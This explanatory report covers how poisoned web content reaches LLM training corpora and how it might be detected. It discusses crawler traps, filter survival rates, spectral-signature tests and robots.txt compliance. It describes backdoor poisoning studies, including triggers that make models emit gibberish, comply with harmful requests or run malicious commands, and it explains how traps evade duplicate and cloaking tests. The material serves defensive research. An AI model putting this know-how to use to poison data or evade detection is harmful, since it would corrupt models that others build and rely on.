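# Detecting poisoned web data in AI training sets: crawler evidence and spectral tests

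## How poisoned content reaches a training set, and where it can be detected

Large language models learn from text and code, most of which comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers fetch billions of pages by following links, and other programs clean those pages and turn them into a training set. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to get content into that set. *Data poisoning* means placing content in training data so that the trained model behaves worse, or behaves as the attacker wants.

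Some people look for poisoned data in the crawl by studying the rules a site sets for crawlers, how its pages behave, and where each document came from. Others search a trained model's internal numbers for a statistical trace of poisoned examples. "Crawler policy analysis" and "spectral fingerprinting" are descriptive labels for these two approaches, not names of established fields. The usual term for the statistical trace in research papers is "spectral signatures". No established method combines the two approaches.

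### Traps, poison and junk

Website operators who object to AI crawlers can use two kinds of tool. A *tarpit* answers a crawler with an endless set of linked, generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. A *poisoning service* supplies readable text or code with deliberate errors for sites to pass on to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured deployed tools of both kinds, including the tarpit Nepenthes and the poisoning service Poison Fountain, and sorted them by goal. It classifies tarpits as attacks on availability, meaning the crawler's ability to do its job, and poisoning services as attacks on integrity, meaning the correctness of what a model learns.

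A tarpit works if it wastes a crawler's time, even if none of its text reaches a model, whereas a poisoning service works only if its documents get through every later step. A tarpit page that gets into a training set is also bad training text, whatever its maker intended.

Most research on poisoning concerns a narrower problem, the *backdoor*. This is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The faulty code from a poisoning service has no trigger, so a test designed for backdoors may not detect it.

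Web data also contains ordinary junk, such as spam, menus, half-empty pages, duplicate articles and honest mistakes, none of it meant to do harm. *OpenWebMath* (2023), which describes a collection of mathematical web text, reports that the public archive Common Crawl has over 200 billion pages, with significant amounts of low-quality and duplicate content. Engineers designed today's filters to catch junk, so they can miss a deliberate error in a tidy paragraph.

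### One page, from crawl to corpus

The owner of a small website could publish a short programming guide and serve crawlers a version with one wrong function call.

A well-behaved crawler first reads the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists what crawlers may and may not fetch. Those rules, together with the crawler's own rules for what to fetch and when to stop, make up *crawler policy*. If the crawler fetches and stores the guide, the stored page is a *capture*. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl holds 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, and 479 million of the addresses were new. Common Crawl counts 2.14 billion pages in the August archive.

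This stage offers the most evidence about the guide. Common Crawl keeps the raw responses, metadata, plain text, robots.txt files and failed responses in separate file sets. Its index, which Hugging Face also hosts, has one row for each crawled page, with the host, language, file type, outcome of the fetch and a pointer to the stored bytes. An analyst can see the site's robots.txt rules on the day of the crawl, or count how many new addresses each page of a host led to. Analysts can't do this with commercial crawlers because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, their operators don't publish what they fetch or store.

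After the crawl, the guide enters a *curation pipeline*, the sequence of text extraction and language, quality and duplicate filters that turns a crawl into a training set. First, a program such as Trafilatura or Resiliparse keeps what it identifies as the main text and discards the rest of the page, including menus and scripts. This also removes some legitimate text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced reader comments in stored pages with test text, and 71.9% of the replacements survived extraction. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also deletes every web address from the text, which removes the links that would reveal a tarpit. After these steps, an analyst has the words and any metadata the corpus builder saved, such as the source address and the time of capture.

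Filtering follows. FineWeb, a widely used public training set, is a good example, and *GneissWeb* (2025) gives a compact list of its steps:

- a blocklist removes the addresses of adult sites;
- a language classifier keeps documents that score at least 0.65 for English;
- simple rules remove repetitive or malformed text;
- after a round of duplicate removal, most of the rules from an older dataset called C4 weed out more.

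*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of the extracted documents pass the English threshold. Graf and colleagues measured the losses at each stage of the Dolma 3 pipeline. Of the extracted pages that carried their test comments, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier. The combined *survival rate* (the share of documents of a given kind that pass the filters) is about 5.5%. The survival rate of the whole pipeline, which also includes losses at extraction, is roughly 4%.

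These filters leave some evidence, because they record each document's scores and the name of the rule that rejected it. But they were not designed to find hostile insertions. They score whole documents, as Graf and colleagues stress, so one wrong function call in an otherwise clean guide barely changes any score.

Duplicate removal can expose a site that serves the same few pages under thousands of addresses, because those pages form a cluster of near copies. The usual method, MinHash, finds documents that share most of their short word sequences. FineWeb ran it separately on each monthly crawl. RefinedWeb also removed long passages repeated word for word and dropped addresses that a previous crawl had visited. A generator that writes fresh text for every request leaves no cluster, and neither does the guide, because there is only one copy of it.

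So the guide may well end up in the corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a pipeline that produced 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 96 crawls. Training on the guide changes the model very slightly. After training, the model's behaviour and its *representations* can also be examined. A representation is the list of numbers that encodes an input at one of the model's internal layers.

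A model's behaviour is the weaker evidence of poisoning if the poison is a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a backdoor and tested both on the usual benchmarks. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%, so nobody could have identified the poisoned models from these scores.

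The operator of a tarpit or poisoning service controls only what its own address serves, while the corpus builder decides what to crawl, extract, filter and admit, and what evidence to keep.

### Two families of detection

Crawl evidence concerns the source of a document more than its wording. An analyst might note that a host produces new links faster than any crawler can follow them, or that its operator has announced a trap in a public forum. This does not require a trained model or a judgment about whether a paragraph is true. However, the evidence is coarse, because a verdict on a host covers all of its pages, good and bad. If an attacker posts a poisoned comment on a respectable newspaper's site, the crawl record looks normal. A builder who discards addresses and timestamps also cannot use this evidence later.

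Spectral tests look for poison in a trained model's representations of the examples. If poisoned examples share something that clean examples lack, such as a trigger, their representations may all be shifted in the same direction. An unusual direction of variation of this kind is called a *spectral signature*, a term Tran and colleagues introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). In the procedure that *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) summarises, the defender averages the representations of all examples with the same label, then applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. The test doesn't use a page's address, so an attacker can't evade it by using a reputable site. But the defender needs a trained model first and must run it over every suspect document. The poison must also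 leave a common trace, and unrelated mistakes spread across a thousand code files may not leave one.

### How much poison is enough

The poisoned samples that detectors must find can be a tiny fraction of a training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the backdoors they tested needed a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed percentage of the data. Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining (the long first phase of training, on web text) had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. For a large model, even a tiny percentage is an impractical amount of text.

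The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

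They designed the poisoned documents to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how surprising the text is to a language model. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size.

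The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was less than one-twentieth as large.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a trigger that switches a model from English to German. They also saw it in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, using a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

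The figure of 250 is not a general constant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor survives the safety training a commercial model goes through before release. Further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and in a smaller test, backdoors planted during pretraining did not persist through later fine-tuning.

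More harmful behaviour seems to need more poison. Hu and colleagues tried to poison models that operate a computer so that they would run a malicious command. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% after the full training process. None of these runs was repeated, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result isn't conclusive. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, about 2,000 times its share in the largest 250-document run, the most effective design worked on about 93% of test prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

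Clean data can weaken the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples, even when the behaviour being taught is mild. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments that taught models to answer one named person in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best result of each run stayed between 42% and 62% however much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, clean data diluted the effect once a batch (the examples used for one update of the model) held less than one poisoned example on average.

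General damage follows another rule altogether. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much worse a model becomes on clean text, with no trigger involved. They fitted the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, with a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poison's share of the training data, and C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. The formula uses the poison's share rather than its amount, so adding clean data reduces the damage. The 250-document result is therefore not evidence that a few hundred bad pages can make a large model worse overall.

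### Why most alarms are false

For a simple backdoor, a detector may have to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of any size. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A detector finds 90% of them, and its *false positive rate*, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. Although these rates seem good, the detector flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about 0.2% of its flags are right.

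The trouble comes from the sheer number of clean documents, and only a much lower false positive rate cures it:

| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100,000 | 225 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 225 | 2% |
| 0.001% | about 1,000 | 225 | 18% |
| 0.0001% | about 100 | 225 | 69% |

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) concerns documents that a question-answering system looks up while answering. It states that when attacks are rare, false alerts also outnumber true detections in this setting unless the false positive rate is extremely low.

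How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged document. If a person has to read each one, at a minute apiece, the 100,000 false alarms take about 1,670 hours. A detector whose flags are wrong 99.8% of the time is useless if a flag leads to a public accusation or a ban on a whole website.

False positives matter less if the builder deletes everything the detector flags. The 100,000 clean documents lost this way are 0.1% of the corpus, and corpus builders routinely discard far more than that. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through reconstructions of three public pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7% of them, the C4 pipeline 15.3% and the DCLM-baseline pipeline 0.2%. Much of the rejected material was junk or not in English, but nobody had to check each page for merit before it was discarded.

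The deletion leaves 25 poisoned documents, well under the 100 that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. To get 250 past this detector, an attacker would have to place about 2,500, assuming that each has the same chance of being caught. An attacker who knows how the detector works will try to lower that chance.

Deleting flagged documents does more harm when the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of text. Wrongly deleting 100,000 documents spread evenly across 100 million has no noticeable effect. If most of them are in one small language, or one style of technical manual, the model may lose much of what it could have learned there. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to find smaller languages easier to saturate with poison, so anyone building a corpus in such a language has a greater need for a detector, even though they can spare less of the text it wrongly flags.

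## What a crawler can observe when it meets a trap

While fetching pages, a crawler can record details that the stored text won't show, such as how long a page took to arrive, how many new links it held and how the site responded to a request for its robots.txt. A corpus builder could use these records to spot a trap before any of its pages reach a filter. This is difficult because traps differ considerably, and many legitimate websites behave like one of them.

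### Four traps and the people who run them

Nepenthes is a tarpit that a programmer known as Aaron B released in January 2025. A site owner installs it under one path of a website and links to it. Any visitor who follows the link gets a page of nonsense that loads very slowly by design and links only to more pages of the same kind. The nonsense comes from a Markov chain, a program that chooses each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025) used Homer's *Iliad* as the sample.

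According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B suggests two uses for the program. A site owner can hide real pages among so many false addresses that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or try to waste as much of an AI company's computing power as possible.

Gergely Nagy's Iocaine uses the same maze idea but shows the maze only to suspected crawlers. It works with a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request for a site and decides which program should answer. Suspected crawlers get generated pages, and everyone else gets the real site. According to an early README, Iocaine itself is not designed to slow crawlers down. Nagy told Open Source Security (2026) that he named it after the undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride* because ordinary visitors should never come across it. Zhang and colleagues found that its pages contain word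 strings, titles, metadata and links, but no article. Nagy wants to spoil the crawlers' data as well as protect his server. In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he claims that Iocaine immediately removed about 94% of the bot traffic to his site.

Poison Fountain requires less work from the site owner, who only adds a forwarding rule. When a request matches the rule, the owner's server fetches a document from the Poison Fountain feed and passes it to the crawler. Miasma is a small proxy program that does this forwarding and generates nothing itself. The documents read like technical documentation, source code or news, and the developer wants models to learn their mistakes. Three members of Zhang's team read 322 of them and found at least one defect in 68%. One document was a fluent report of a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that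 doesn't exist. The developer runs the generator centrally, so a new version reaches every participating site at once. It had 11 new versions between February and June 2026, so a detector fitted to the wording of one version could be out of date within weeks.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for its customers, has offered a maze called AI Labyrinth since March 2025. The maze adds hidden links within a customer's pages to lead unwanted crawlers into AI-generated articles. Cloudflare has said it keeps these articles factually accurate to avoid spreading misinformation. The company wants to waste the crawlers' time and to identify them, since few people would click several pages deep into irrelevant text.

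The site owners' most practical complaint is the load on their servers. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler made more than a million requests to the repair site iFixit in one day, and that OpenAI's made more than 3 million requests to a joke website with billions of linked pages. Some owners are also angry that crawlers ignore their stated wishes. Aaron B has wider political grievances and calls Nepenthes partly a work of art. Only a minority of owners use traps so far. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers instead, according to Zhang and colleagues.

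Someone who claimed to run an AI company wrote on the forum Hacker News that a crawler could easily avoid a trap like Nepenthes. Aaron B replied that even Google failed to do so, citing several million lines of server logs. Neither published a test. The companies' formal commitments are about robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and OpenAI among the operators that promise to respect the file, and ByteDance and Perplexity among those that don't. If owners always used robots.txt to mark their traps, a crawler that kept this promise would avoid them.

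### Does obeying robots.txt keep a crawler out?

On the site that *Nepenthes tarpit* describes, robots.txt forbids every crawler from fetching anything, so only a crawler that disregards the file can reach the maze. Obeying robots.txt is enough to avoid a trap like this one, and it takes no extra computation.

But this depends on the owner having written the rule. Zhang and colleagues inspected the robots.txt files at the public addresses where the tools' developers run them. The file at the Nepenthes site blocks crawlers only from the download directories, not from the maze. Poison Fountain returns generated content at every address, including robots.txt. A crawler that requests the rules there gets faulty code or prose instead, and by convention a site without rules is open to all crawlers. Even a crawler that obeys robots.txt would therefore go on to fetch the poison. If the Nepenthes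 site was already this open in early 2025, Google's appearance in Aaron B's logs is no evidence that Google broke any rule.

A website that forwards requests to Poison Fountain normally still has its own robots.txt, which may or may not disallow the poisoned pages. The same is true of a site running Iocaine. Its owner decides for each request whether to serve garbage, and the design doesn't require that decision to match robots.txt, so the owner could allow a crawler in robots.txt and still serve it garbage.

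Ordinary websites use robots.txt to close their internal search results, shopping baskets and login pages, so a closed path is not a sign of a trap. The university website that Kim and colleagues studied closed two error pages and a secure area. A crawler should treat the file as a request and obey it, but the file gives almost no evidence of what the closed paths contain.

No-follow marks are weaker still. A no-follow mark is a request that crawlers not follow a particular link. Cloudflare puts these marks on the links into AI Labyrinth, so a crawler that respects them should stay out. Many blogs also put them on every link in readers' comments to discourage spammers, and most of those links lead to normal pages. Neither Zhang's nor Kim's team tested whether no-follow marks protect crawlers, so that protection is only inferred from how AI Labyrinth works.

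### How far crawlers obey

Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt file of one busy university website to see how crawlers responded. For the first two weeks, they requested a 30-second wait between pages. For the next two, they disallowed most crawlers from all but one section, and for the last two, from the whole site. At the university's request, eight crawlers kept their access, including Googlebot; most of the eight were run by search engines. The researchers used an earlier period with hardly any restrictions as a baseline.

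The researchers scored each crawler on each rule. The delay score was the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. The score for each of the other two rules was the share of requests that went to permitted addresses. Under the full ban, the only permitted address was robots.txt.

| Crawler | Operator | 30-second delay | One section open | Everything closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
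| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

Across all categories of crawler, average compliance fell from 61.8% for the delay rule to 31.4% for the single-section rule and 26.1% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to follow stricter rules.

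The scores in the delay column overstate compliance, because a crawler that visits rarely will leave 30-second gaps whether or not it follows the rule, and the researchers counted a single visit as full compliance. GPTBot's 30.5% looks odd next to its perfect score under the stricter rule, but a crawler working from an old copy of robots.txt could produce that pattern. Applebot may have been following the rules for Googlebot, which allowed access in this experiment. Apple's documentation says Applebot does this when a robots.txt file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot.

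During each of the two stricter periods, 15 of 47 crawlers did not request robots.txt. On three other websites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers requested it at least once every week. An owner who adds a trap and disallows it in robots.txt on the same day could therefore catch a crawler that follows robots.txt but hasn't fetched the new version.

Impostors could also lower a well-behaved crawler's score, since any program can claim to be Googlebot. Kim and colleagues looked for crawlers with more than 90% of their traffic from one network and treated the remaining traffic as suspect. They found 18 such cases, but the suspect traffic was small. For Googlebot, it was 33 of 9,103 visits. The university already blocked some impostors, so other websites may see more of them.

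The compliance scores all come from one website in early 2025. On that evidence, a full ban would have kept ClaudeBot and GPTBot out of a maze but done almost nothing to stop Bytespider.

Counting requests for robots.txt is a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, a talk to an internet measurement group, Silvers (2026) described a fictional company website he built to attract bots. It has a valid robots.txt, a practically endless supply of generated pages and no rate limit. It served a billion requests in five months. GPTBot made 150.7 million of them and asked for robots.txt five times, while OpenAI's separate search crawler asked for it 194,888 times. One of the two may read the file for both, in which case we can learn little from GPTBot's five requests. ClaudeBot asked for the file 244,916 times and still made 63.1 million requests, because reading robots.txt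 doesn't protect a crawler from an endless website whose owner welcomes crawlers.

### A queue that never empties

A crawler keeps a queue of addresses it has found but not yet fetched. On an ordinary website, the queue grows at first and then shrinks, because more and more links point to pages the crawler already knows. In a maze, the queue should keep growing.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a local copy of Iocaine and a control site they made from real web text. The two had the same page size and number of links per page, and differed only in the number of available addresses. The crawl of the control site ended after 395 requests because nothing was left to fetch. Iocaine supplied 4.37 new addresses per request, and when the crawler reached the researchers' 1,500-request cap, 5,053 addresses had not been fetched.

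The figures fit a simple rule. Each request takes one address off the queue and adds *r* new ones on average, so after *n* requests the queue holds about

(*r* − 1) × *n*

addresses. For Iocaine that gives 3.37 × 1,500, or about 5,055. On the control site, the crawler found each page once and fetched it once, so *r* averaged 1 over the whole crawl and the queue ended at zero. At the moment when the control site ran out, Iocaine's queue would have held around 1,330 addresses if it grew at a steady rate.

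This warning comes late, however, because nearly every link on the first pages of any website is new. The control site had as many links per page as Iocaine, so the two queues probably looked much alike for the first few dozen requests. A crawler has to fetch perhaps hundreds of pages before the difference is clear, and by then it has already stored the garbage on them.

Legitimate websites can produce the same curve. A shop can generate more pages than it has products if it gives every combination of size, colour and price its own address. A search page that links to related searches can have the same effect. A calendar with a "next month" link differs slightly because each page adds exactly one new address. Its *r* is 1 and the queue never grows, but the crawl never ends, so a rule that checks only for growth would miss it.

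A bigger problem is that large honest websites, such as an encyclopedia or a forum with a million threads, would also have a long and growing queue after 1,500 requests, and nobody would want to leave them out of a training set. The experiment compared one maze with one 395-page site, so it shows that the signal exists but doesn't give a false positive rate for large honest sites. A crawler operator would need that rate before using the signal to reject anything.

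### What a page limit buys

The simple remedy is to stop crawling each host after a fixed number of pages, whatever it contains. Zhang and colleagues point out that a crawl of Iocaine ends only when the crawler reaches its own limits. The table gives the calculated effect of different limits on their two sites and on a maze spread over 25 subdomains (addresses such as archives.example.com and news.example.com, which a crawler may count as separate hosts).

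| Limit per host | Pages from the 395-page site | Pages from the maze on one host | Pages from the maze on 25 subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1,500 | 395 | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| 10,000 | 395 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

With a limit, a crawler wastes only a small, fixed amount of time in a tarpit, which largely defeats the tarpit as an attack on availability. The limit protects the training set much less. If it is 1,500 pages, a single host can still contribute six times the 250 documents that were enough for the simple backdoors in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Tarpit text contains no trigger and filters remove a lot of it, but someone who wanted to plant a backdoor could serve poisoned pages within the same limit. A poisoning service that reaches crawlers through many small websites may never come near the limit on any of them.

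Lowering the limit to 100 pages makes the crawler miss three-quarters of the legitimate control site. Common Crawl's June 2026 archive averages about 51 pages per host, so a limit of 1,500 would probably not affect most hosts. It would affect some large reference sites and forums, which contain a lot of the useful text.

The case in the last column of the table is plausible. Silvers listed the 25 busiest subdomains of his fictional company, and 16 of them had each received more than 9 million requests. He theorises that many bots treat every subdomain as a separate website when they decide how much traffic to send. He didn't test this by comparing the site with and without subdomains, but given these counts, any limits the bots have are probably either very high or easy to multiply by adding subdomains. A crawler could instead count pages across the whole registered domain, but that would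 penalise blogging platforms, where thousands of unrelated people each have their own subdomain.

### Slow pages and changing pages

An unusually slow response can be a sign of Nepenthes, which sends its pages slowly, but it is a poor sign of most other traps. Iocaine leaves any slowing to the proxy in front of it, and Silvers's site responds in about 10 milliseconds. Ordinary servers also slow down often, sometimes because of the crawler itself. Silvers reports that traffic he attributes to Alibaba's Qwen overwhelmed his server at one point. A small library's or archive's server under that kind of load would look like a tarpit to the crawler causing it.

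Zhang's team did not measure this signal. They left the delay out when they reproduced Nepenthes because it doesn't affect the text. A crawler can drop a slow connection after a few seconds without determining why it is slow. It loses little by doing so because it fetches from many websites at once, though it may miss some good pages on slow servers.

A crawler can get another kind of evidence by fetching the same address twice. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, and 98.0% of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected from the feed were unique. A crawler that returned to a poisoned address a minute later would probably find a completely different document, whereas a real programming guide would rarely change that much so quickly.

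A news front page, a weather forecast or a list of share prices normally changes. Even a static article may come with a new advertisement or an updated count of comments. The comparison would have to measure how much of the main text changed, and perhaps check whether the page still had the same subject. That seems workable, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it as a detector, and the 98.0% figure doesn't measure how often legitimate pages change.

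A trap's designer can also defeat the test easily. Silvers's program turns each address into a number and uses the number to choose from lists of prepared text, so the same address always produces the same page. The site can offer tens of billions of addresses without storing any of the pages, and each page looks like a file that has sat on the server for years.

Crawlers rarely collect this evidence by accident. Silvers counted 969 million different addresses in roughly a billion requests, so the bots on his site almost never requested the same page twice. An operator who wanted the comparison would have to make extra requests, but fetching one page per host a second time would have added only about 2% to Common Crawl's June crawl.

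### Different text for different visitors

Iocaine and Poison Fountain both rely on giving crawlers content that people don't see, which search engines call *cloaking*. A crawler can test for this by requesting the same address twice, once under its own name and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the results. The test would miss Nepenthes, which gives the same maze to anyone who follows the link. An Iocaine site should return garbage to the crawler and a real article to the browser.

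Comparing one copy of a page served to a crawler with one served to a browser isn't enough, because the page might have changed between the two requests. With two copies for each visitor, an analyst can check whether the crawler's copies differ from the browser's by more than copies served to the same visitor differ from each other. Even then, the difference may be legitimate, because websites choose a language by the visitor's location, send shorter pages to phones, put articles behind a paywall, or test two designs on different people.

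Iocaine could make the comparison misleading. According to its current README, it serves "poisoned URLs", addresses that exist only in the maze. If anyone requests one later, even with a real browser, Iocaine can treat the address as coming from a crawler's queue and serve garbage again. A tester who opened an address from the queue in a browser would then see garbage in both the crawler's copy and the browser's, and might conclude that the site treats everyone alike. The tester would have to start the browser from an address found elsewhere, such as the site's front page, and preferably use an unrelated network.

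The test also raises a question of etiquette, because the crawler operator has to disguise its requests as an ordinary reader's, a practice site owners complain about. The Qwen traffic in Silvers's logs, for example, had a Chrome user agent and listed Google as the referrer. An operator could limit the test to a few pages on hosts that already look suspicious, but the owner of an honest site could not distinguish it from actual disguised crawling.

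Zhang and colleagues did not run a two-visitor comparison, so its value against these tools is inferred from their design. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI chatbots, shows how easily a site can give every visitor its own text. The researchers put 20 websites about fictional people and companies online. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them with different values for each visitor. It told visitors apart by the name they gave and the network they came from. An average site had 592 distinct visitors.

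After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. If a chatbot repeated at least two details that the server had given to only one visitor, they took this as evidence that the visitor had supplied data to the chatbot. They estimated the chance of two such matches occurring by luck at about one in a million. They traced the sources of 18 chatbots.

ChatGPT's answers contained details served to OpenAI's declared search crawler. Claude's contained details served only to Brave's search crawler, a connection that was already public. Perplexity and Qwen returned details served only to Googlebot, a connection neither had publicly acknowledged. Those Googlebot visits came from Google's own network, so they were genuine. Six chatbots, including Grok and Kimi, used text collected by visitors posing as ordinary browsers, and Kimi appeared to rotate through a long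 list of browser names.

This makes it difficult for a site owner to target a trap. A rule that sends GPTBot and ClaudeBot to Poison Fountain misses any collector that identifies itself as Chrome. Adding Googlebot to the rule might reach several chatbots whose makers never visited the site, but it would also fill the owner's own search results with nonsense. Seiden and colleagues also found that withdrawing content later has little effect. After they took half of the sites offline and blocked crawling of the other half in robots.txt, 12 of the 18 chatbots still repeated details from both groups, probably from stored copies.

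The study mostly concerns pages that a chatbot looks up while it answers a question, and Seiden and colleagues say that two months is probably too short to detect text entering training data. Different crawlers may collect pages for search indexes and for training sets. To find out whether a trap's output has reached a training set, someone has to search for it in a public archive.

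## Tracing trap output into Common Crawl and FineWeb

The simplest way to find trap output in a public archive is to start from addresses known to serve it. An analyst looks up each address in the archive's index, then downloads the stored pages to check that they contain generated text. Zhang and colleagues used this method to trace output from three tools to Common Crawl, and from one of those tools to FineWeb.

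### Looking up an address

Common Crawl publishes a separate index for each monthly crawl, with one line per capture. According to Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, each line gives the time of the capture, the outcome of the fetch, a hash of the contents, and a pointer to the stored page. A hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. An analyst can use the pointer to download that page alone.

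Common Crawl has a separate index for each month, so tracing an address from January to June means searching six indexes. *The Columnar Index Is Now the URL Index* (Common Crawl, 2026) recommends Common Crawl's second index for looking up long lists of addresses.

An entry in the index proves only that the crawler requested the address and got a response. That response may be an error message or a normal page from a site that also runs a trap. Zhang and colleagues therefore downloaded every archived page and counted only those in which they could verify tool output.

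### From 173 candidates to three sources

They collected their list of addresses from Reddit, where they searched the forum that Poison Fountain's developer created, threads in which people claimed to have deployed a tool, and 4,022 other posts. A separate scan had picked out those posts because they linked to code repositories or known trap sites, or mentioned ways to block crawlers.

The search produced 173 candidates, but most were not traps, including news articles, code-hosting sites, placeholder addresses and a company that sells bot blocking. Blocking all 173 would have removed a lot of good text from a corpus to exclude a handful of traps. The researchers kept only the eight public addresses that a community member had disclosed as serving generated content.

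Three of the eight had verified output in Common Crawl, each in at least two of the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 | 16 |
| Self-built tarpit on a blogger's website | 179 | 55 | 124 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 | 140 |

The six crawls hold about 12.8 billion pages by Common Crawl's announced totals, so the 704 captures are roughly one page in 18 million.

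The other five addresses yielded nothing, each for its own reason:

- one blocks AI crawlers;
- one uses the visitor's browser to produce its text, so Common Crawl stored the page without it;
- one returned only messages telling the crawler to slow down;
- one served ordinary blog pages;
- one, an independent deployment of Poison Fountain, has no record in Common Crawl at all.

The missing deployment matters because Poison Fountain is supposed to reach crawlers through other people's websites. The developers of the three tools run all three sources in the table themselves. The 14 Poison Fountain documents, ten of code and four of text, came straight from the developer's feed, and a corpus builder can exclude them by blocking one address. These counts are no evidence that any participating website has put a poisoned document into Common Crawl. But the list included only one such website, which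 is far too few to conclude that none has.

### The biggest source was not on the list

Zhang and colleagues also looked up two hosts that Iocaine's developer runs, a documentation site and a code forge, where programmers store and share code. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from these two hosts, almost eight times as many as from the three disclosed sources combined.

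The researchers left these documents out of the main count because no post in their Reddit data disclosed the two hosts. This seems right, since the main count is meant to show what can be found through public disclosures. Including the Iocaine hosts would have made the Reddit list look much better at finding traps than it was.

The excluded documents also show how much a list like this can miss. The Reddit disclosures led to only 11.5% of the 4,917 distinct documents the researchers knew of. The true share is at most that, because the researchers may have missed other trap sites.

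A corpus builder would normally want text from documentation sites and code forges. Iocaine shows its maze only to suspected crawlers, so a person checking either site in a browser would probably see nothing wrong.

### When duplicate detection helps

A corpus builder without a list of sources might hope to catch trap pages as duplicates. According to Common Crawl, the hashes in its index can identify duplicate captures, so an analyst can look for them without downloading any pages.

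Deduplication works best on the self-built tarpit, which reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses. One page appears under 13 of them. Deduplication removes 124 of the tarpit's 179 captures (69%), leaving one copy of each of its 55 pages. Nepenthes has separate text for each address, so deduplication removes only 16 of its 511 captures. Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, and all 14 of its captures are different.

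This also means that nobody can trace Poison Fountain by matching hashes. If an analyst downloaded a document from the feed and searched for its hash in Common Crawl's index, the search would find no match, even if the archive were full of Poison Fountain documents. A crawler that visited the same address a minute earlier would have received a different document with a different hash.

Mismatched hashes are not a sign of a trap either. In an example from Common Crawl's documentation, its crawler captured Common Crawl's own "Get Started" page twice in October 2025, two days apart, and the two captures have different hashes.

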